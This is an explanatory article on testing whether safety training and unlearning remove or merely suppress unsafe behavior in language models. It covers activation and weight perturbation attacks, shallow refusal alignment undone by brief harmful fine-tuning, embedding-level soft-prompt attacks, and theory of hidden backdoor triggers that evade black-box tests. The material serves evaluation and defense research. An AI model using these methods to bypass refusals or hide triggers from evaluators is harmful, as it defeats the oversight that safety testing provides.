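# Testing whether training removed an unsafe behavior by perturbing a model's activations and weights

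## Suppressed behavior and removed behavior

Model tampering tests whether safety training has removed an unsafe behavior from a language model or only hidden it. The tester makes a small change to the model's internal signals, or to the numbers that store what it learned, and sees whether the behavior comes back. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, and some of what they pick up is dangerous, such as how to attack computer systems or work with hazardous pathogens. Developers respond with refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, or with unlearning, which aims to make it lose a chosen body of knowledge. They usually check the result by asking the model questions. The model passes if it refuses or answers wrongly, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach.

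### The parts a tester can change

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them using information from the surrounding tokens. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and they exist only while the model is processing a particular text.

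The weights, or parameters, stay the same from one text to the next. They determine how each layer turns incoming activations into outgoing ones, and they store whatever the model retains from training. In each training step, an algorithm uses a batch of examples to compute which way each weight should move to reduce the model's error (the gradient), then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Pretraining on web text takes an enormous number of these steps. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, usually with smaller adjustments.

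Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside a large one, and their product is added to the large matrix as a correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Two distinctions

A capability is something a model can do under some condition, while a tendency is something it does by default. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a capability without reference to the model's final output. A model possesses a capability over some range of inputs if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer throughout that range. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, but only 8-bit numbers. The paper acknowledges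 that this definition is idealized, but it allows for a model that possesses a capability and never displays it.

Suppressing a behavior or a piece of knowledge makes it hard to reach, while removing it takes it out of the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a demanding standard for removal. A fact counts as removed only if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the fact been different. They concede that safety may not require this much, since information that nobody can access does no harm. However, it is hard to show that nobody can access it.

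*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, separates methods intended to remove a behavior from those intended to suppress it, and describes suppression as the pragmatic choice. Removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and can damage the model's other abilities. The meaning of a test result depends on the method's aim. Refusal training is not meant to delete knowledge, so finding hazardous knowledge in a model trained to refuse does not show that the training failed. The useful measure is how much effort the tester needed to find it. Finding the same knowledge after unlearning contradicts the claim that the model has lost it.

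### A model that denies knowing dates

Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing when historical events happened. Before this training, the model gives 1975 as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and 1980 as the year Pac-Man was released. Afterwards, it answers "I don't know" when asked for these or any other historical dates.

Two different networks could produce those answers. In one, the early layers still identify the event and the middle layers still retrieve the year, so the activations there encode 1975. But a component near the end responds to questions about dates by raising the probability of "I don't know". In the other network, the weights no longer contain any link between Juan Carlos and 1975.

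If the tester cancels the late component's contribution to the activations, the first network answers 1975, while the second can only guess. The tester can also fine-tune both networks to give the dates of some events, including Pac-Man's release. Because one component was blocking all the dates, the first network may then also give the correct date for Juan Carlos's accession, which was not in the training examples. The second network learns the date of Pac-Man's release but can still only guess the date of the accession.

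For this to work, the facts must be hard to guess. Deeb and Roger give the example of the year the World Health Organization was founded. General knowledge of history narrows the date down, but is not enough to distinguish 1948 (correct) from 1949. A model could answer one such question correctly by luck, but is unlikely to score highly on many of them that way.

A real network might instead block each date in a different place. Training it on the date for Pac-Man would then not recover the date for Juan Carlos, even though 1975 was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger raise this possibility about their own test.

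### What the main methods do to the network

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which is text containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text on which it should perform as before. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also tested several versions of the model that others had trained to refuse. The table covers the methods most relevant to what follows.

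| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Raises the probability of a refusal after a harmful request. The knowledge itself is not a target. |
| Gradient difference | Increases the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | Disturbs the activations that forget-set text produces in a few chosen layers, and holds the activations for other text steady. |
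| Representation rerouting | Turns the activations for an unwanted topic at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers no longer receive the usual signal. |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | Searches for the activation change that does most harm to the model's behavior, then trains the weights to behave well in spite of it. |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, then adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little. |

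Gradient difference has the simplest formula. It minimizes −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L is the model's error on each set and α is the weight on the retain set. If α is zero, the training does nothing to preserve the model's other behavior.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) splits the model into a first part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. In LAT, an inner search looks for a change δ to the activations, no larger than a limit ε, that maximizes the error L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where y is the correct output. The outer training adjusts the weights to minimize the error under this worst-case δ. Developers can combine LAT with other methods, and Che and colleagues include a version of RMU that uses LAT.

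One reason to suspect suppression, even before testing, is that standard fine-tuning supervises a model's behavior directly and its inner knowledge only indirectly, as Casper and colleagues point out. Some methods also leave most of the network unchanged. In Che and colleagues' implementation, RMU retrained only layers 5, 6 and 7, and gradient difference and representation rerouting used LoRA adapters. Such limited changes can keep knowledge from reaching the output, but information held in the untouched weights remains.

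### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that this happens. They trained small models on artificial tasks so they could control which capabilities pretraining produced. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter appears in a string, usually a and occasionally b. They then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared one more time than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's as before and adding one.

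The models behaved much as that shortcut suggests. Fine-tuning had added a thin function g, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper", on top of the old capability f, so the model computed g(f(x)). When they deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the ability to count a's recovered and performance on the new task fell. They could also read the number of a's from the activations with a simple classifier called a linear probe. How thin the wrapper is depends on the training. The effect was clearest at the smaller of their two fine-tuning learning rates (which set the size of each weight update). At the larger one, the probe lost some accuracy when the old capability was only loosely useful for the new task.

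A second experiment came nearer to ordinary language. The researchers pretrained models to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained the models back towards twists, next to a control model whose pretraining had contained none. Several of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists quite often before this last stage began, which muddies the comparison. Two of them started level with the control:

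| Steps of training back towards twists | Two fine-tuned models | Control, no twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models had a head start, which is consistent with the capability having survived. But the control caught up, so a behavior's appearance after retraining is weak evidence that the capability survived unless we know how quickly a model without it would have learned the behavior.

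These were toy models, but work on language models in 2026 suggests that unlearning can also suppress information without removing it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that a linear readout could still recover information about supposedly forgotten data from a model's activations, and that the amount remaining correlated with the model's susceptibility to known reconstruction attacks. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, treating the model as a backbone that builds internal representations and a decoder that turns them into text. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can push the information visible in the output close to zero, while the information in the backbone stays above a lower bound that the decoder cannot affect.

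However, a failed probe doesn't prove removal, because information can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations the probe reads. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, although prompts can still draw out the knowledge. A successful probe can also mislead. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most left the supposedly deleted information easy to restore. But restoration also worked on models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because general features from pretraining were enough. Image classifiers may also differ from language models in this respect.

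### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in a reply the change from safety training appears, whereas the wrapper finding concerns where in the network a change sits. They compared the safety-trained chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had no safety training. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

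Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". The base Llama model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its replies to start with a short refusal, that rate fell to as low as 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training. It had already learned in pretraining to continue a refusal as a refusal, which is an ordinary pattern in language.

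The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore bring the answer's probability to zero by suppressing only the first token, while the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1.

If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, that would also explain why a little fine-tuning can undo it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and the largest shifts in probability came at the first tokens. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model, strongest over the first five tokens, the harmful share ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is better evidence than the divergence curves because it shows that constraining the early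 tokens changes the outcome.

They also tried to make the training deeper by adding examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When forced to begin with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 51.5% of the time before this training and 2.9% afterwards. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though often somewhat less than the original.

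Later work has mostly accepted the finding and tried to explain it. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a model tends to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Once a reply has opened with a refusal, even the base model continues it with some confidence, so the gradient at the later tokens is small. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is below C√(2ε), for some constant C. The proof assumes near-certainty, however. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose steeply after the opening, but they argue that values around 0.5 already count as high, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is just C. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking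 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation, in which early tokens receive stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the pattern as the known state of current models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that the evidence fits selected models and settings, and that it does not show that safety as a whole is a filter appended to an unchanged network. This narrower reading seems right, because the depth of the effect depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became compared with the model without safety training, as a difference in log-probability. The new order raised the average difference between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If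 the logarithms are natural, even the baseline of 3.3 means that a typical unsafe token well into the answer was about 27 times less likely than in the model without safety training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations at that point. A linear classifier could use these activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation grew clearer as the reply got longer. This suggests that a model partway through a harmful answer may still carry a strong signal that the answer is harmful, but the signal may have too little effect on the next token to stop it.

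## What testing through prompts can establish

Testing a model with prompts can show that it is unsafe, but it cannot show that no prompt would make it unsafe. Suppose a scoring rule S gives each reply a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Let X be the set of all prompts the model accepts and T the set a tester has tried. T is part of X, so its worst score cannot be higher than the worst score in X:

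max of S over T ≤ max of S over X

A prompt test measures the worst behavior among the replies sampled, which gives only a lower bound on the model's worst possible behavior. If one reply scores 0.9, the worst case is at least 0.9, but if a thousand replies all score 0, the worst case could still be anything from 0 to 1.

### How the bound depends on the search

Trying every prompt would show whether any of them still triggers the unsafe behavior, but there are too many to try. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁰², possible strings of 20 tokens. Che and colleagues point out that this is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Most of the strings are gibberish, but a tester can't skip them for that reason. In their work on latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues list unintelligible text among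 the known ways around safety training, along with encoded prompts and languages that had little training data.

Testers have to search instead, and a better search can raise the bound substantially. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a small Llama model on the biographies of 200 fictitious authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove two of them. On ordinary questions, several of the methods scored above 0.91 for "forget quality", which measures how closely the model behaves like one that was never trained on those two authors. The researchers then had a second language model write prompts to extract the facts, using eight strategies such as role-play and false claims of authority, and revise the prompts that failed. The unlearned models leaked information in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a model with no unlearning. When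 the researchers only asked the questions in seven other languages, they measured 2.95% leakage.

These rates are rough. A reply counted as a leak if the judge model scored it above 0.2, so partial answers could count, and a manual check of ten replies agreed with the judge on only seven. Still, a tester who had stopped at the translated questions would have reported a lower bound near 3% for models that leaked far more under a more persistent search.

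Testing even a single prompt takes more than one try, because software usually picks each token of a reply at random according to the model's probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. They found many prompts where this probability was below 1% but not zero. The model refuses such a prompt nearly every time but occasionally gives a useful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes guaranteed limits on the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt by expanding parts of the tree of possible replies. Extending the method to distributions of prompts is still future work.

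### What random sampling rules out

Random sampling doesn't bound the worst case, but it does bound how often failures occur. Suppose the model fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p. It then passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 10,000 trials without a failure,

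(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. In general the limit is close to 3/n.

This is less reassuring at the scale of a public service. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. At 3 failures in 10,000, a billion prompts would produce 300,000 failures. If we treat every failure rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, then after 10,000 clean trials the probability of at least one failure in the next 10,000 is still about 50%.

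Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by using the elicitation probabilities themselves, which are informative even when every sampled reply is harmless. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the test. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are useful for planning, but they don't set an upper limit on the probability.

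Both the 3-in-10,000 limit and these forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. A string that random sampling would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries contributes almost nothing to p, but someone who finds it can send it a thousand times a day. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt to the model's replies. The choice of distribution matters even without an attacker. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would give replies that consume excessive computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution.

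### A trigger that the tests never meet

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows how wrong a black-box test, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, can be when the distributions of inputs in testing and deployment differ. The model in the paper has a hidden yes-or-no variable that some inputs, called triggers, switch on. Triggers have probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment, where δ is larger than ε. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow, then sold to someone who lives where it always snows.

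The argument compares this model with a safe one and relies on two assumptions. The first is that the two models give identical outputs on inputs without a trigger, so a tester can't tell them apart using those inputs. The second is that their outputs never overlap on trigger inputs, so a single trigger input is enough to tell them apart. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all other inputs, with losses ranging from 0 to 1.

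The simplest result concerns a passive tester, who draws m random test inputs and estimates the risk in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that no test input contains a trigger. When none does, the tester sees exactly what a safe model would have shown. The two models' true risks differ by at least δL, so the tester's best guess is halfway between them, which is off by at least δL/2 for either model. The 4 in the formula is therefore somewhat conservative.

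If a trigger appears in each test with probability 10⁻⁶, a tester who runs 100,000 tests has a (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 90%, of never meeting it. If a tenth of deployment inputs contain the trigger and it always causes the maximum loss in the unsafe model, that model's true risk is 0.1 and the safe model's is 0. By the theorem, the average error must then be at least 0.023 for one of the two models. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

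Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who chooses each input based on earlier replies. To keep those replies from helping, the construction chooses triggers with a random hash function, so that every input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far. After m queries, the chance of having found a trigger is at most mε, and the guaranteed error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). But this construction makes triggers equally rare in deployment, so δ drops out of the formula. With the numbers above and L equal to 1, the guaranteed error is about two ten-millionths. An error that small might matter if a single failure were catastrophic, but it is negligible as an error in average risk, so the adaptive theorem is much weaker than the passive one.

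Srivastava uses cryptography to restore a large gap. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and counts as a trigger when f(π) = x. If each part is n bits long, a tester who picks both at random finds a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In deployment, someone with the key computes the matching π for every x, so every input is a trigger. Cryptographers believe such functions exist but haven't proved it. If they do exist, no tester with realistic computing power and without the key can tell a model with this trigger from a safe one noticeably better than by chance.

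Srivastava acknowledges that the theorem has to assume f is embedded in the model, where the tester can't run it separately, because anyone who can compute f forwards can choose π first, calculate x from it and set off the trigger at once. The assumption may be reasonable for a tester who sees only replies, but it fails for one who has the weights and manages to locate f in them.

The same preprint includes a theorem about testers who look inside the model. It assumes they have samples from deployment and a probe that detects the hidden variable with known accuracy, but their advantage comes from the samples, and the probe adds nothing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples by Srivastava's formula. A tester who has deployment samples could instead run the model on them and average the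 losses, which needs only about 740 samples for the same accuracy.

The preprint also contains a mathematical inconsistency. An extension covers triggers that change the output only partly. When the change is complete, its adaptive bound should agree with the main theorem, but as written the bound falls to zero. The passive result doesn't depend on the extension and is easy to check by hand. It applies to models built to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava says it does not show that ordinary trained models behave this way, although researchers have planted hidden triggers in real models.

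### What access to the model adds

Two years earlier, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the practical case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors can't try every input, so they use rules of thumb to decide which ones are relevant, and their choices bias the results. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box testing also doesn't examine the parts of a system separately, so if a filter catches harmful replies before the user sees them, an auditor can't tell whether the model would have refused by itself.

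When they wrote this, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had mainly black-box access, as far as the public knew. They recommend white-box access instead, which covers the weights, activations and gradients and lets auditors fine-tune the model. To limit the risk of theft, a developer could let auditors run any tests they like on the model without letting them copy it.

White-box access helps even a tester who only wants to find bad prompts, because gradients show which token changes are promising. The result is still a prompt attack, so it gives a lower bound. The audit paper also claims that withstanding white-box attacks gives stronger assurance than withstanding black-box ones. That is plausible, but whether withstanding a white-box attack bounds what prompts can do depends on the attack.

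### When an internal test bounds every prompt

An upper bound requires a search over something that includes all the prompts, and activations can provide it. As in latent adversarial training, split the model at some layer into a lower part f and an upper part g. Take a prompt x of 20 tokens and any replacement x′ of the same length. Each has one activation vector per token at the chosen layer, so the tester can subtract them position by position:

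δ = f(x′) − f(x)

Adding δ to the activations for x turns them into the activations for x′, and the upper part then computes what it would have computed for x′:

g(f(x) + δ) = g(f(x′))

Now let D be a set of permitted perturbations that contains this difference for every possible 20-token replacement. One member of D reproduces the most harmful replacement prompt, so the most harmful perturbation in D is at least as bad:

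max over δ in D of S(g(f(x) + δ)) ≥ max over x′ of S(g(f(x′)))

If the worst perturbation in D scores 0.1, no 20-token prompt scores above 0.1, and the tester learns this without trying any of the 10¹⁰² possible prompts.

Searching over activations instead of prompts is a relaxation, the optimization term for replacing a hard search with an easier one over a larger set. Activations are easier to search because they vary continuously. A tester can adjust them slightly by following the gradient, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. Casper and colleagues give a related reason for training on perturbed activations. Many activation states correspond to no real input, and they expect these extra states to help expose failures that a search through inputs would miss.

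### Why a real test may fall short

The argument fails if D is too small. Testers usually cap the length of δ, and the cap has to be large enough to reach the replacement prompt whose activations are farthest away. They can calculate a large enough cap at the embedding layer, where each token has just been converted to a vector. If no two token vectors are more than R apart, two 20-token prompts differ by at most √20 × R, or about 4.5R. Deeper in the network, a token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so there is no fixed list of vectors to measure. Finding the farthest prompt there may be about as hard as finding the most harmful one.

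Other sensible restrictions also shrink D. In their latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues kept every perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples, to keep attacks out of irrelevant states. A prompt from outside the batch can produce activations beyond that range. Activation steering searches a smaller set still, because it adds the same vector at every position, whereas changing the prompt normally shifts the activations by a different vector at each position.

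Even with a large enough D, the tester has to find the worst perturbation in it. Gradient methods can stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a distant point scores higher. Suppose the worst prompt scores 0.6 and the worst perturbation 0.9, but the optimizer reaches only 0.5. The tester would then report a score below what a prompt can achieve. So the measured result of an activation attack is a lower bound on the maximum over D. It is an upper bound for prompts only if the optimizer gets close enough to that maximum, which a single run can't show. Several runs from different starting points that end at the same score would be encouraging, but they could all miss the same distant point.

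Perturbing a short prompt's activations also doesn't cover longer prompts. A 500-token prompt has 500 vectors at each layer, so a tester can't write it as a shift of a 20-token prompt. The tester has to repeat the test with more positions to cover the longer prompt. This is worth doing because a longer prompt can hold enough examples of compliance to get a model past its refusals. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) got a small Llama model past its refusals with 32 to 64 such examples. In the replies they print, 16 or fewer did not work.

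A subtler problem is that the match with x′ is lost from the second token of the reply onwards. The model computes the first token from the activations at the prompt's positions, which now match x′ from the chosen layer upwards. It then appends that token and processes it from the bottom of the network. At each layer, the new token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens, and below the chosen layer those still come from the original prompt x. The new token therefore reaches the chosen layer with activations that x′ would not have produced.

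This matters when the tester rates a full written reply, but it need not matter for a multiple-choice test, where the tester can read the answer from the first token. An attack at the embedding layer avoids the problem because no lower layer holds the original prompt, so the entire reply is the one x′ would have produced. Of the internal tests, an embedding attack therefore has the strongest claim to give an upper bound on what prompts can elicit, provided that the set is large enough, the optimizer succeeds and the length is right.

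### When the bound says nothing

A larger D makes the inequality more likely to hold, but it also includes more states that no prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering normally produces such states. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Under assumptions that fit the usual way of initializing and training models, a steered activation has probability zero of landing exactly on one of those points. If someone chooses the vector to force a match at one position, the match almost surely fails at the next. This is consistent with the inclusion argument, which allows a separate vector at each position and only needs D to contain the prompts' activations.

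They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. A token-by-token search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they took the nearest available tokens anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

The theorem covers only exact matches, but a tester cares about behavior. Activations that are merely close to the steered ones could produce the same reply, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for later work. Very different activations can also lead to similar behavior. As the researchers added examples of compliance to the prompt, the Llama model refused less, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. So a prompt may still get the harmful answer even if no prompt reproduces the steered state.

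In one of their comparisons, steering succeeded 91% of the time on a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with latent adversarial training, but forcing the reply to open with a cooperative word failed on all 572 harmful requests. The same prefix attack worked on 92.8% of those requests with the ordinary version of the model. Perhaps the internal test greatly overstates what text can do to the trained model, or perhaps a better text attack exists and nobody tried it. These results don't show which is true, because the 0% is only a lower bound on how often text attacks can succeed.

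An extreme enough perturbation can force a model to produce any output. One of the two networks that denied knowing dates no longer contained any link between Juan Carlos and 1975. But a 20-token prompt in a model with 4,096 numbers per vector gives the tester 81,920 numbers to adjust. With the question fixed in advance, an optimizer could probably find a change that makes even that network print 1975. The tester would have supplied the answer through the perturbation. Every model would then score 1, and the tester would learn from the bound only that no prompt scores above 1.

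A prompt can supply the answer that a test is looking for. If the correct answer is 1975, a model that knows no history will still give it when asked to repeat that number. The worst case over all prompts is therefore meaningless as a test of knowledge unless the tester excludes prompts that contain the answer.

Che and colleagues deal with this by using universal perturbations, each optimized to work across many prompts. A single fixed change can't contain the answers to questions it wasn't optimized on, so a higher score on those questions suggests that the knowledge is in the model. However, this restriction narrows D again. Suppose an attacker appends the same ten tokens to every question. At the embedding layer, replacing ten placeholder tokens with the attacker's ten produces the same shift for every question, so a large enough set of universal perturbations at those positions includes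 every such attack. In deeper layers, the shift varies with the question, so one fixed perturbation can't reproduce it. If the attacker instead rewrites the prompt for each question, universal perturbations don't cover the attack at any layer.

### Changes to the weights

No comparable argument exists for weight attacks. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and a short fine-tuning run reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible weights. That part may not contain a model that answers a plain question the way the original model would answer the most effective attack prompt.

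Che and colleagues compare their approach to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of attack, so a model could resist fine-tuning and still give way to a prompt. Their data include a mild example from before any unlearning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Their best prompt attack raised this to 75%, and their best tampering attack only to 71%.

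Fine-tuning has been called a conservative estimate of vulnerability to prompts because, in tests on unlearned models, it usually recovered more of the removed capability than the best of five prompt attacks. This result is empirical, so it has to be measured again for new models and new attacks. It also depends on the prompts those five methods found, and a stronger search could find prompts that outperform fine-tuning on the same model.

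## Tests that perturb activations

An activation attack keeps the model's weights frozen and searches for a change to its activations that brings back the behavior training should have stopped. Most of these attacks run the same optimization loop and differ in where they make the change, how large it can be and how many prompts it has to work on. Others skip the optimization and add or remove a direction that the tester found beforehand.

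### The optimization loop

The tester first chooses a layer and the token positions to perturb. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb only the prompt's positions, so the perturbation affects the reply only through attention to the prompt's tokens.

The loop also needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the behavior the tester is looking for. In Casper and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training, the attacker pushes the model away from the correct output, and any wrong output will do, including gibberish. Sheshadri and colleagues give the attacker a particular unwanted reply ỹ and minimize

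L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where f and g are again the lower and upper parts of the network and δ is the perturbation. L is usually the cross-entropy, which for a one-token reply is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token.

At each step, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves δ a short distance the opposite way. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, the software scales it back to length ε:

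v = δ − α∇L

δ_new = v if ‖v‖ ≤ ε, otherwise εv/‖v‖

Here α is the step size. The permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ε, and the scaling projects v back into that ball, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent.

Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers, with ε = 1 and α = 1. The current perturbation is (0.6, 0.2) and the gradient is (−0.3, −1.0). Subtracting the gradient gives (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The first number is unchanged and the second has risen by 0.6, so the predicted fall in the loss is about 0.6. If the loss for a one-token target was 2.3, the probability of that token rises from about 10% to about 18%.

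Some attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number moves by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, the example would go from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3). Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) used this version on image classifiers in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They limited how far each number could move instead of limiting the length of the whole perturbation vector.

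When the search ends, the tester freezes δ and scores the model. A low loss shows that the attack can produce its target text. To find out whether the attack has restored a general behavior, the tester has to apply the same δ to prompts not used in the search.

### What the settings do to the result

The choice of layer determines how much of the network still has to work normally. Every layer processes a perturbation made at the first layer, so a correct date probably has to come from the model's own retrieval. Activations at the last layer feed directly into the next-token scores, so a perturbation there can raise the probability of "1975" in any model, even one that never learned when Juan Carlos became king. Success at a late layer is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows the date. However, an early perturbation may fail to disable whatever blocks the answer near the output,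 so failure at one layer is weak evidence that perturbing other layers would also fail.

The size limit, ε, matters just as much. At ε = 0 the test is an ordinary prompt, while a large enough ε can force almost any output. Success with a small perturbation suggests that the model was close to the behavior. What counts as small depends on the layer, because typical activations are larger in some layers than in others.

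Kumari and colleagues set a limit on the size of the perturbation in each layer by first attacking the input. They measured how far the adversarial images moved the layer's activations, averaged this over the test images, and made the limit proportional to the average. With these limits, adversarially trained image classifiers were more vulnerable in their inner layers than at the input. The same method would work for a language model, using known attack prompts, though an undiscovered prompt might move the activations further than any of the known ones.

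That result is consistent with the classifiers being robust at the input, because a robust network can have fragile parts. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. If the lower part of a network magnifies changes by at most 2 and the upper part by at most 3, the whole network magnifies them by at most 6, so robust parts guarantee a robust whole. The network's actual Lipschitz constant may be much lower than 6, because the lower part may never produce the changes to which the upper part is most sensitive.

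Kumari and colleagues also searched for pixel changes that would reproduce the perturbed activations. These changes lowered a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% under a standard pixel attack. The two attacks were about equally effective on two sets of color photographs. Mishra and colleagues' failure to recover prompts from steered activations suggests that this kind of search is probably much harder in language.

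A tester also has to decide whether to fit a separate perturbation to each prompt or to look for a universal one. The universal search minimizes the average loss over N prompts:

(1/N) Σ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

A per-prompt attack tests how badly the model can behave on one question. A universal perturbation has to exploit something the questions share, such as a single component that blocks every date. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks would be easier to interpret and would hit the most prominent mechanism behind an unwanted behavior. Universal attacks would be less effective against a model that blocked each date in a different place.

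### Embedding attacks

At the embedding layer, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, leave the instruction as it is and add one or more free vectors after it, which need not correspond to any token. With e for the instruction's vectors and a for the added ones, each step is

a_new = a − α · sign(∇L(F(e, a), y))

where F is the whole model after the embedding layer and y is a cooperative opening. There is no projection, because they wanted the worst behavior they could find and set no limit on size. They avoided changing the instruction's own vectors, since the attack might then overfit and spoil the text that followed.

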